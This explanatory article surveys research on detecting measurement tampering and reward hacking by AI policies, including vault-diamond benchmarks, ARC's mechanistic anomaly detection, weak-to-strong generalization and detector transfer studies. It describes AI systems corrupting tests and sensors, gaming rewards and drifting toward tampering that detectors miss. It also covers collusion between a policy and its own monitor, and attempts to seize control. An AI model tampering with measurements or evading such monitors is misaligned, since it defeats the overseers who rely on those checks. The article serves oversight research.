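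Suppose the predictor forecasts that all three vault readings will be good. Rob reads the computation behind the shine prediction and then has to deduce the other two predictions without looking at them.

If the episode is a real positive, Rob comes across a step familiar from trusted episodes. Whenever this step gave a certain result on those episodes, the predictor predicted that all three readings would be good. (A human would recognize it as the step that computes whether the diamond is there.) It gives that result again, so Rob deduces that the hardness and the printed contents will look good too.

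Suppose the protector creates a fake positive by replacing the shine function with one that always returns 5. The predictor expects a reading of 5 because it has processed the replacement function. Nothing Rob learned from trusted episodes connects that function to hardness, so Rob can't predict the other readings. This failure leads the detector to flag the episode.

This procedure uses no examples of tampering, and the tamperer's choice of trick doesn't matter as long as it leads the predictor to a good reading by an unfamiliar route. But Rob stands in for an algorithm that nobody has written. Exclusion fine-tuning was the simplest attempt to capture the idea, and its success on the vault data probably had another cause.

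The argument also fails if the predictor has no shared step for Rob to find. Roger and colleagues describe how this could happen with their function correctness dataset. A predictor might check each test separately to see whether the lines of code it runs contain a mistake. It would then make perfect predictions for the dataset's faulty addition function without ever determining whether the function adds. They think their other three datasets probably do have consistent relationships, but they are unsure about this one.

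They know of no simple test for whether a predictor computes the outcome first, so they built datasets in which this seemed likely. For instance, to predict what a program will print, a model probably has to track the program's important variables, including the list that holds the diamond.

A predictor that computes the outcome on trusted episodes might predict it differently on untrusted ones, and stronger policies make this more likely. If the trusted episodes contain short functions, the predictor might judge them by following each line, but judge thousands of lines of optimized machine code by general features of the design. Rob would then be lost on honest episodes as well as tampered ones. The detector would still flag the tampering, but it would also flag so much honest work that its AUROC could fall to near 0.5.

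### Building the detector from the policy

A detector can also fail because the policy has learned more than the model whose activations the detector reads. Roger and colleagues propose to remove this difference by turning the policy itself into the measurement predictor.

The policy is a language model that produces actions. Developers would fine-tune that model to predict measurements, using episodes they have already measured. They would then apply a detection method to its activations, score how suspicious each episode is, and use the scores to decide which episodes the policy should learn from. None of this requires labeled examples of tampering. Developers can repeat the process when the policy improves, so they would build the detector for a more capable tamperer from a more capable model.

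Roger and colleagues think it might be enough to discard a fixed percentage of the most suspicious episodes. If 10,000 episodes have good measurements and 400 of them involve tampering, a detector that ranked them perfectly would let us remove every tampered episode by discarding the top 10%, along with 600 honest ones. Only the ranking matters, so a drop in all the scores would not change which episodes are discarded if their order stayed the same. More tampering would be a problem, however. If 2,000 episodes involved tampering, at least 1,000 of them would remain.

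The researchers also suggest using differences in knowledge as evidence. Developers could train a series of predictors of increasing ability and compare their predictions for the same episode. In some domains, predictions might change slowly as ability increases, then abruptly once a predictor is capable enough to detect the tampering. The abrupt change would reveal the tampering, but only if at least one predictor is that capable.

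The most direct statements of the case for transfer are in the comments on the essay *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (Greenblatt, 2023). One reader objected that training against a detector teaches a policy to hide tampering as well as to avoid it, and that a smart enough policy will end up hiding it. Another commenter, who wrote of "our detection strategies" and so presumably worked on them, replied that the hope was for detection to scale with the power of the model by using structure inside it. Detection could then apply even to extremely powerful models.

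Another defender of the approach sketched a training scheme. An AI system takes thousands of actions, and human raters read a report on the consequences for, say, a codebase, a bank account or a factory. Their ratings become the reward, which a detector lowers if the system has interfered with the report, its inputs, or how the raters feel about it. The commenter mainly hopes that such interference is "clearly different in the AI's 'mind'", so that a fixed technique can identify it without adjustments along the way. Some actions would fall into a gray area, but the commenter expects raters with enough time and measurements to avoid catastrophic mistakes about them.

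Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, describes a similar intuition in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. A system trying to complete its task probably has different thoughts from one working out how to deceive its overseers, so its activations should differ systematically too.

A probe fitted to one model would generally be meaningless for another, because each model's activations encode information in their own way. Developers could still reuse the method for fitting the probe. If the argument is right, detectors that developers refit to each new model should have a small transfer loss, but there is much less reason to expect a frozen detector to keep working. Refitting also doesn't improve the trusted set, which still contains only what people can understand.

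The argument also assumes that a strong policy represents the facts the detector needs. One commenter expects powerful models to represent whether they are tampering, but it is less clear that they will represent whether their code works. A policy that habitually overwrites the function that runs its tests, like the one in *Steering RL Training*, does not need to compute whether its solution is right. A probe for whether the code works might then find nothing, but a detector like Rob, which looks for good measurements produced in an unfamiliar way, could still succeed.

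Using the policy as its own detector creates a further risk, which Roger and colleagues call collusion. Training pushes the predictor to be accurate on average, but it could still fail in rare cases. Because the policy and the predictor come from the same model, those failures might coincide with the policy's most dangerous actions. A predictor that was wrong about one episode in 100,000 would look excellent in testing but be useless if that episode were the attempt to seize control. Roger and colleagues also mention applying their methods to smaller, separate language models, which would have less opportunity to collude but would also know less than the policy.

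### Strong models with weak supervisors

If people can't label a strong policy's tampering, a detector has to learn from a supervisor less capable than the policy. Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* studies when this can work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

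When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, so it did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes. This took a training method that also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels fell far short of what GPT-4 could do.

The experiment didn't involve tampering, and "weak" and "strong" describe a supervisor and its student, not two tamperers. It is relevant because a detector built from a strong policy has to learn about the true outcome from measurements that are sometimes wrong, as the student did.

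Encouraging confidence might help because the truth may be more prominent inside a strong model than its supervisor's errors. But Greenblatt points out that "what humans think" could be more prominent still, especially in a model trained on human writing or on measurements that are often corrupted, and then confidence would not be enough. Burns and colleagues also found no technique that reliably improved results, which Greenblatt counts as some evidence against a general solution.

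Greenblatt nevertheless thinks tampering detection is considerably more likely to work than weak-to-strong generalization in general. A weak supervisor can be wrong for many reasons, including ignorance, and its mistakes need not have anything in common. In the tampering problem, the measurements are good enough to establish the outcome unless something interferes with them, so all the errors that matter come from interference. These errors share a structure that techniques can look for: consistent relationships with an abnormal cause, and perhaps traces of failed tampering attempts. Greenblatt knows of no particular reason for this structure to break down in a model that has a prominent representation of the measurements.

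This advantage depends on measurements being reliable when there is no tampering, which is hard to ensure for software. A faulty program can pass incomplete tests by luck, and even a perfect tampering detector would not flag it, because no tampering occurred.

Greenblatt thinks the main weakness is instead that the researchers have no definition of measurement tampering precise enough to determine whether a given dataset has the right structure. This makes the argument hard to test, because a defender can attribute any failure, such as the one on function correctness, to the dataset lacking that structure.

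Good results on familiar cases may also be a poor predictor of results on unfamiliar ones. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025) raises the concern that a strong model could behave well in areas its weak supervisor knows about and badly where the supervisor knows nothing. A model turned into a detector could likewise score every trusted episode correctly and get the untrusted ones wrong. Greenblatt's reason for optimism applies only if the detector has learned to look for an abnormal cause.

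One of the commenters thinks it quite plausible that simply asking a model whether it tampered will work even for powerful models, relying on generalization from cases that people understand. The commenter says this might fail for a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, that is trained by reinforcement learning to design useful proteins. If nobody understands why the proteins work, nobody can provide the correct answers needed to train the model to report honestly on them.

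### Asking whether the normal reason still applies

ARC's proposal covers more than measurement tampering. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) describes mechanistic anomaly detection as flagging an AI's output when it arises for unusual reasons, compared with the reasons behind its outputs on a trusted set of inputs. The method has to distinguish between these reasons, but people don't have to understand them.

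A mechanistic detector is supposed to respond only when the model processes an input abnormally, no matter how strange the input looks. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it would be a poor monitor for a strong policy, whose honest work may look unlike anything in the trusted set.

Paul Christiano set out the procedure in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Overseers begin with cases where a diamond appears to stay in its vault because it does stay there. They find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why the model predicts the diamond will appear safe. When the model makes the same prediction about a new case, they test whether the explanation still applies.

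Suppose the explanation is that the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement, so the same light reaches the cameras in each frame. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable.

Leaving an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond wouldn't help the robber. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. In the robbery, somebody carefully engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while keeping it on camera for the normal reason. If this is right, even a perfect forger would be caught, because the diamond would appear on camera for a different reason.

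A real model would have many reasons for predicting that a diamond will appear safe, and overseers might not know which ones are good. ARC proposes using how often each reason occurs. Suppose overseers are sure that bad reasons account for less than a small fraction ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector searches for such a set that doesn't explain the model's prediction in a new case, and raises an alarm if it finds one.

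Here is an invented example, in which each case has exactly one reason.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Alarm if ε = 0.2% | Alarm if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | No |
| The lock stops a thief | 7% | No | No |
| A guard stops a thief | 2.5% | No | No |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.4% | No | Yes |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
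| A reason absent from trusted cases | 0% | Yes | Yes |

When ε is 0.2%, a set of reasons must cover at least 99.8% of the trusted cases. The detector can leave out tampering, since the other reasons cover 99.9%, but not the dog, since leaving it out would reduce coverage to 99.6%. So only tampering and new reasons raise an alarm. When ε is 1%, the detector can leave out both the dog and tampering and still cover 99.5%, so an honest case that depends on the dog raises a false alarm.

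In the bottom row, the detector should catch new kinds of tampering, but it may also flag new kinds of honest work. ARC gives the example of a model trained on cases in which nobody attempts a robbery. If a policy later invents a clever defense and stops a robber, the detector may flag the defense as abnormal, just as it would flag sensor tampering. This would be a serious drawback, because developers want capable policies for their ability to find new solutions.

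ARC's tentative answer is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The detector would trace the causes of the camera image and the plate reading back to the point where they first meet. If a clever new defense saved the diamond, both readings look good because the diamond is safe, as in trusted cases. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the causes bypass the diamond and meet only at the robber's plan. The detector could then accept the new defense and reject the tampering, although neither occurred in the trusted cases. This argument also relies on consistent relationships, since the diamond should explain why the two readings agree.

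All of this requires a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply, a way to find explanations for large models, and a way to check whether they hold in a particular case. Jenner and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. In a separate post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC examines whether a detector can always tell mechanisms apart.

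The proposal has not become much more concrete since 2022. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC writes that mechanistic anomaly detection would cure reward hacking if it worked, but that nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture and he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set the proposal aside for now while it tries to understand why trained models perform well.

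ARC's current plan includes another way for oversight to keep up with a stronger model. Winer describes monitoring a model throughout its training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. Whenever the model learned a fact, the overseers' tools would gain it too. Their estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe would then account for a harmful plan even if it relied on chemistry that no human knows.

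In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director endorses the basic intuition behind the 2022 proposal and describes two bets that ARC's work depends on. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which the director puts at less than 50-50.

The second bet matters most for stronger tamperers. Training produces more complex behavior as models get larger. Overseers can keep up if the effort needed to explain that behavior grows at a similar rate, but not if it grows much faster. ARC's director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

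## The case that detection decays

The opposing view is that even detectors that work well at first get worse as tamperers improve. Better tamperers leave fewer mistakes for a detector to learn from, and training against a detector rewards whatever tampering the detector misses. Some tampering may also be impossible in practice to tell from honest success, even for someone who can inspect every computation inside a model.

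### Skilled tamperers leave less evidence

The evidence-of-tampering probe, the best method overall in the 2023 benchmark, learns from episodes in which the measurements disagree. It relies on failed tampering leaving evidence, such as cameras that disagree or footage that is obviously fake. When honest work fails, by contrast, the thief gets the diamond and every camera shows an empty vault. Roger and colleagues say their most promising approach depends on this property. They are not sure that the idea is fully coherent, and they accept that some kinds of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail.

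Suppose there are three measurements, and a policy that hasn't achieved the outcome manages to corrupt each one with probability p. Assume, for illustration, that the three attempts are independent. All the measurements look good with probability p³ and all look bad with probability (1 − p)³, so the share of attempts that leave inconsistent measurements is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

Here are the expected results of 1,000 attempts by three policies of increasing skill.

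| Chance of corrupting each measurement | All look good | Measurements disagree | All look bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 750 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 970 | 30 | 0 |

The share of attempts that leave evidence falls from 0.75 to 0.27 to 0.03, while successful tampering becomes almost eight times as common.

As the policy gets better at tampering, botched attempts make up a smaller share of the disagreements between measurements, because disagreements with innocent causes don't become rarer. Suppose that 10,000 episodes include 1,000 tampering attempts, and that faulty sensors cause disagreement in 2% of the other 9,000, or 180 episodes. Tampering then accounts for 81% of all disagreements when p is 0.5, 60% when p is 0.9, and only 14% when p is 0.99. A developer with millions of episodes could still collect thousands of botched attempts, so scarcity alone might not matter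 much, but a probe trained on the disagreements at p = 0.99 would mostly learn to recognize faulty sensors.

The assumption of independence can be wrong in ways that favor either side. A coding agent that replaces the function that runs the tests corrupts every result at once. A clumsy attempt probably crashes the program, so even a weak policy may never produce a mixture of passes and failures. Roger and colleagues are more hopeful about tampering made up of separate parts that a model has to represent individually. They built their text properties dataset this way, so a fake positive needs three separate changes to the passage, and these changes are only moderately correlated.

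Developers can encourage this structure by adding measurements that are hard to corrupt together. With 20 independent measurements, a policy that corrupts each one with probability p = 0.99 would leave a disagreement in 18% of its attempts, and with 100 it would do so in 63%. But 100 unit tests that all run in the same program are far from independent, so they are closer to one measurement than to 100.

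### Mistakes that could have happened

Even when a measurement predictor expects a skilled tamperer to succeed, it might represent the possibility that the attempt fails. Roger and colleagues hope that predictors will treat visible evidence of tampering as plausible whenever an action attempts to tamper. A probe could then detect flawless tampering even if the policy never made a mistake. Nobody knows whether predictors work this way. The benchmark's modified stories give reason for doubt, because the probe there learned whether the auditor would notice tampering rather than whether it was happening.

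One way to expose the hidden evidence is to delete some of the policy's actions and use the predictor to see what the measurements would then be. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses this idea in a critique of ARC's plans that ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections.

The vault example shows how this could work. In the fake positive described earlier, the protector replaces the shine function, replaces the printing function and adds a hard rock. Without the rock, the hardness reading would be bad and the other two would still be good. Of the eight ways to keep or delete the three actions, six (75%) make the measurements disagree. The rate is the same for a tamperer with p = 0.5, so deleting actions at random would in effect turn a perfect tamperer into a clumsy one. In the matching real positive, the protector adds a piece of glass, which the robber takes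 instead of the diamond. Without the glass, the robber takes the diamond and all three readings are bad, so they still agree.

The method is harder to apply to longer episodes because twenty actions have more than a million subsets, although a developer could test a random sample of them. A policy could also evade the method by delegating. If it hires someone to tamper with every camera, deleting the decision to hire them leaves the vault empty and every camera showing that it is empty. Deleting an honest action would have the same result.

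The method may also flag a policy that protects the measurements. Suppose a thief tries to steal the diamond and fake the camera footage, and the policy defends both the diamond and the cameras. Carrying out only half of this defense would leave some cameras exposed and produce conflicting images, so the honest policy would look like a tamperer. Roger and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own approach. When someone else is trying to tamper, evidence of tampering may appear whether the policy helps them or stops them.

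### Producing partial tampering on purpose

When a policy rarely botches its tampering, developers can still get botched examples from people or from a policy fine-tuned with a weaker penalty for inconsistent measurements. Roger and colleagues think people could probably tamper with some of the measurements even if corrupting all of them at once were too difficult. They suggest running the fine-tuned policy in a separate environment where tampering does less harm.

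Examples written by people in effect come from a weaker tamperer, because they contain only tricks that people can think of. A probe trained on them would have to generalize to the strong policy's other methods. The examples might still be useful if models represent all tampering in a similar way, but that is the claim in dispute.

Fine-tuning the strong policy is more promising because it keeps the policy's knowledge and perhaps its usual methods. But it changes the policy's incentives. If the measurements no longer need to agree, the policy might corrupt only the easiest one and never plan a convincing cover-up. Its episodes would then come from a capable model doing an easier kind of tampering. A better source would be a policy that attempts the full cover-up and fails for an unrelated reason, such as unexpectedly lacking permission to edit a file. Developers could place such obstacles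 at random so that the failures depend less on the policy's skill. The separate environment would also need to offer the same opportunities as the real one, or the policy might never use its best methods there.

Either source has to be updated as the policy changes. Partial tampering from last year's model again comes from a weaker tamperer, so this approach supports refitting a detector more than keeping an old one.

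### Rewarding what the detector misses

A detector that only raises alarms doesn't directly affect how a policy behaves. But developers may also want to use its verdicts in training, for example by withholding reward from suspicious episodes. A policy can then keep its reward either by working honestly or by tampering in a way that the detector misses. In a reply to *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a commenter called simon objected that a smart enough policy will end up tampering undetected.

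Detection can decay even if the policy has no information about the detector. Suppose the policy can approach hard problems in three ways. Honest work produces good measurements half the time. Crude tampering always produces them, but the detector flags 90% of it. Subtle tampering also always produces them, and the detector flags only 20% of it. If flagged episodes earn nothing, the three approaches earn reward 50%, 10% and 80% of the time. Suppose also that the policy starts with 90% honest work, and that after each round of training it uses each approach in proportion to the rewards that approach earned.

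| Rounds of training | Honest work | Crude tampering | Subtle tampering | Tampering that the detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 83% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 5 | 89.6% | less than 0.1% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 45.0% | less than 0.1% | 55.0% | 20% |

The detector seems to work at first, as total tampering falls from 10% of episodes to about 3%. But by the tenth round, most episodes involve tampering and the detector misses four-fifths of it. This happens even though the detector has not changed and the policy has learned no new ways to tamper.

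Subtle tampering becomes dominant here because it earns reward more often than honest work does. If honest work succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 80% for subtle tampering, the tampering would slowly disappear. A stronger policy may evade the detector more often, but it also solves more problems honestly. The argument that subtle tampering will dominate is therefore most convincing for problems at the edge of a policy's ability. There will usually be some of these, because developers give stronger policies harder work. Penalizing flagged episodes would make detectable tampering less attractive but would not deter tampering that the detector never flags.

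Another commenter estimates that detecting bad behavior once a model is in use is less than 5% of the problem, and that the rest is making a model that doesn't behave badly. Using a detector to make such a model runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize for it. The commenter concludes that developers have to learn their standards for bad behavior as training goes on instead of fixing them in advance. On this view, targeting measurement tampering loses much of its advantage, which was that developers could say beforehand what kind of error to look for.

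The defender who proposed combining human raters with a detector replied that the raters would supply the changing standards. This helps if interference with the raters' information remains a distinct category as the policy changes, which a third commenter doubts. If developers provide many examples of what counts as tampering, the most rewarding behavior left is probably something that falls just outside the definition but has most of the same effects. The policy would also have an incentive not to develop the sharp internal distinction between tampering and honest work that the defender's scheme needs.

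simon thinks the danger depends on whether a policy can drift into tampering by small steps. When users rate a model's answers, helpfulness can shade gradually into manipulation. Penalizing answers that look manipulative would then produce a model that takes care not to look manipulative. Rewriting the reward directly is a bigger jump, and simon doesn't expect a policy to make it if early training rewarded the behavior that developers wanted. If a detector did catch such a jump, simon would shut the system down and investigate, because an assumption behind its training must have failed. Training the behavior away would only hide the problem. A detector used like this is under much less pressure, since its verdicts never become part of the reward.

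One reply was that developers can't assume a policy will never discover tampering. They most need tampering detection when the policy has to find creative strategies that people can't follow, and a search broad enough to find those strategies will probably find tampering too. Early training on problems that people understand may also come too soon to help, because the policy isn't yet very capable and any good habits it learns would have to survive much more training.

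The commenter who doubts that interference stays distinct thinks the problem is modest when people can oversee the work thoroughly, since tampering then brings little advantage. They also expect extreme plans, such as taking over the world to control the reward, to be distinct enough to penalize. The disagreement is mainly about the cases in between, where tampering is advantageous, looks much like ordinary work, and is too complicated for people to recognize.

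### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

The argument that detection transfers assumes that if tampering and honest work produce good measurements by different mechanisms, a detector can tell them apart. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC uses an example from number theory to examine whether this must be true.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. It raises a smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With a = 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 15 fails because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. Every prime passes, and trying a few random values of a catches most numbers that aren't prime.

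A few non-prime numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every value of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. 561 also meets it, but by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so anyone who tried the Fermat test on random numbers would conclude that it detects primes. But if they searched for a number above 100 that passes for every a and is divisible by 3, they could only find Carmichael numbers, because no prime that large is divisible by 3. Something similar could happen when a policy faces a task it can't do honestly. If it searches for actions that lead to good measurements, all the actions it finds will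 involve tampering, even if tampering is very rare among actions in general.

A measurement predictor might resemble the Fermat test. It would correctly predict good measurements both when the diamond is safe and when someone has tampered with the sensors, without computing which is the case. A probe could then not find the answer in its activations, and asking the model would not help either. ARC calls this an extremely weird situation, in which the AI might cause a disaster without in any clear sense knowing that it was doing so.

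The Miller–Rabin test catches Carmichael numbers quickly by using another fact about primes. If n is an odd prime, the only positive numbers smaller than n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² (4,489) by 561 leaves 1, so 561 can't be prime. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable and efficient alternatives in the 1970s. ARC worries that training could likewise produce a predictor that works like the Fermat test, with no automatic way to get from there to a better one.

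ARC's post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. A single exception would make this universal claim false, and the exceptions might be mathematical curiosities with no counterpart in trained models, so the remaining 80% is not the chance that real tampering will be undetectable. The author knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. This is weak evidence for the claim, because counterexamples are hard to search for without a precise definition of a mechanism.

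If no efficient procedure can recognize some tampering that arises in practice, probes wouldn't reveal it, and neither would studying the model's internal workings or training the model to answer questions honestly. ARC thinks these problems might still stay manageable for a long time, possibly even with systems well beyond human ability. But a long period of success wouldn't show that a detector was sound. ARC warns that if developers keep repairing their measurements after each failure, AI systems could work well for years and then fail suddenly and catastrophically.

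One defense ARC considers is to make tampering harder than the task itself, by using many redundant sensors and having AI help find their weaknesses. This would remove the incentive to tamper, but safety would then depend on developers always staying ahead of systems that would tamper if they could.

A less demanding goal is to build sensors that nobody could corrupt by accident. A policy would then have to aim at tampering, and developers could look for that aim in the system that proposes actions, even if the predictor shows no sign of it. ARC sees detecting this aim as the harder part of the plan, since a policy might also find successful actions without distinguishing why they succeed. Still, the Fermat example doesn't carry over easily to a policy, so tampering may be detectable there even when it isn't in the predictor.

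### New solutions that look like tampering

A detector can also become less useful by raising more false alarms on honest policies. Stronger policies find more unfamiliar ways to succeed, and mechanistic anomaly detection may flag a clever new defense along with sensor tampering. Researchers who have worked on the plan disagree about how often this would happen, and nobody can check without a working algorithm. The more pessimistic expect a false alarm whenever a thief brings a new type of drill, while others think it would take something more outlandish, such as a swarm of nanobots.

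A detector that catches all tampering could still become impractical if it also flags honest but unfamiliar solutions. If 10,000 episodes include 100 with tampering and 50 with such solutions, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If a stronger policy tampers equally often but finds honest, unfamiliar solutions in 2,000 episodes, fewer than 5% of the alarms are correct. ARC points out that a system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, and that in some uses developers could send the unfamiliar cases to an overseer. But an overseer who can't follow the policy's actions may be unable to tell which cases are honest.

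A broader definition of the "usual reason" would reduce false alarms but might let tampering through. A policy may always have done whatever it expected to produce the best measurements, in which case it fixes code and corrupts tests for the same reason. The definition has to be broad enough to accept new defenses but narrow enough to exclude "it expected this to produce the best measurements", and nobody has shown how to write such a definition.

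ARC has often worked on a simpler problem that avoids the question of definition. A slow but trusted model determines the right answer, and a detector has to notice when a faster, untrusted model deliberately departs from it. The detector can't run the slow model because that would take too long. Even this simpler problem may be very hard. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search would, but there is no reason to expect its internal computations to match the steps of that search. A detector that looked for matching steps might find none, even when the program was playing honestly.

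Stating the problem precisely might clarify some of these obstacles. *MAD Agenda*, a research proposal, offers several concrete mathematical conjectures and argues that proving or refuting them would be progress.

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell which one a scrambled version came from. ARC thinks that if a model's weights could hide their workings this thoroughly, standard methods of analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. This gives no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles models in this way, but it is one reason ARC plans to monitor models throughout training. Developers who start from weights that another company trained would have missed the chance to monitor that earlier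 training.

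## How detectors fare on tampering they have not seen

The two sides' first disagreement is about whether a detector still works on unfamiliar tampering when the tamperer has not adapted to the detector. In experiments so far, detectors have usually worked well on new examples of familiar misbehavior but often badly on new kinds of misbehavior. Few of these experiments vary the misbehaving system's capability, and the results of those that do are mixed.

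### Policies of graded size

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early study of how reward hacking changes with capability. The researchers trained policies in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They rewarded each policy for a flawed substitute for the real objective, and tried nine such substitutes in all. They varied capability mainly through the size of the policy's neural network, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the policy's actions, or the quality of its observations.

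In five of the nine cases, more capable policies did worse on the real objective. In four of these, behavior changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which the researchers call a *phase transition*. In one traffic simulation, for example, the policy controls cars joining a highway. The real objective is short commutes, but the reward is based on average speed. Small policies merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stop their cars on the ramp, so the highway flows freely but the stopped cars never finish their commutes.

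Someone who had watched only the small policies would have seen nothing like this, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted policy, usually a small one that performs acceptably, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark has five versions of the task and 74 policies, 38 of them problematic.

The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals to compare it with the trusted one. At each pause, they calculate how likely each policy is to choose each action in the current situation, then measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. The suspicion score is either the mean or the range of these distances. The AUROCs below use two standard distance measures, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger.

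| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, objectives wrongly weighted | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road monitored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, objectives wrongly weighted | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID response, political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

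Each detector scores below 0.6 on at least one task. In the third row's task, where large policies block the ramp, both detectors that use the mean do little better than chance, even though a person watching the simulation would notice the stopped cars at once. Choosing the best detector for each task would give at least 0.71 on every task, but a developer without labels wouldn't know which to choose. The scores are also imprecise. The first row's task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, or 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05.

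This experiment varies capability, and the detector's only reference point is a weaker policy. But the policies don't corrupt any measurements, since the average speed on the highway really is high. The detectors also never learn from examples of hacking. They respond to any difference from the trusted policy, so a large policy that drives better might look suspicious too. The low scores show that distance from a weaker policy is an unreliable sign of hacking, but a detector trained on a weak policy's tampering might do better or worse.

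### New tricks by the same authors

Roger and colleagues tested their detectors on new tricks using the vault data. For each version of the dataset, they left out a random quarter of the hard action templates. They tested the detectors on programs built from the missing templates, and the AUROCs were similar to those for familiar templates. They suggest that such detectors might help catch new kinds of catastrophe after a model is deployed, but they did not study this in detail.

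It is a mild test, because the same people wrote all the templates, for the same vault and the same three measurements. The held-out templates were also chosen at random, so many of them probably resemble templates in the training data. If a held-out template replaces the function that reports shine, one that replaces the function for hardness may still be in the training data. And the held-out templates are no more sophisticated on average than the rest, so the test covers new tricks but not more skilled tamperers. A harder version would train detectors on the simplest templates and test them on the most elaborate.

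Even this degree of transfer depended on the model that processed the programs. The main results come from a 350-million-parameter model trained on code. The researchers also tried three Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, which had been trained on little code and were worse at predicting the measurements. The detectors were less accurate on these models, and their results varied widely depending on which templates the researchers held out. A detector may therefore need a model that performs well in the domain to detect unfamiliar tampering.

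### Detectors that learn only what is normal

A detector trained only on normal behavior has no examples of tampering to overfit. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple detectors of this kind on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned both models on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 other names.

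The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the normal names. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the prompts that call for the faulty rule among hard questions with unfamiliar names of both kinds. One typical method averages the activations on the trusted questions and flags activations far from that average, after adjusting for how much they normally vary in each direction.

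Learning only from the trusted questions, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. When the methods could also use the unlabeled test questions, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a large untrusted set, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. No method worked on every dataset. At least one detector was almost perfect on each arithmetic dataset, but many scores on Llama's other datasets were close to chance.

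Johnston and colleagues note that their detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable model, than on Mistral, and ask whether this is a general trend. The scores for individual datasets make that look doubtful. On the five arithmetic datasets, the detectors averaged 0.92 on Llama and 0.90 on Mistral. Llama's disadvantage comes from the other five datasets. On three of these, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. On a fourth, about sentiment, the detectors averaged near chance on both models.

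The remaining dataset is about city populations, and the average there was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. "True" was the right answer to all the easy questions with normal names and to none of the hard ones, which is an extreme shift for any detector. The comparison between the models therefore depends heavily on one unusual dataset. Johnston and colleagues also mention earlier work that found the opposite trend, with larger models making anomalies easier to detect.

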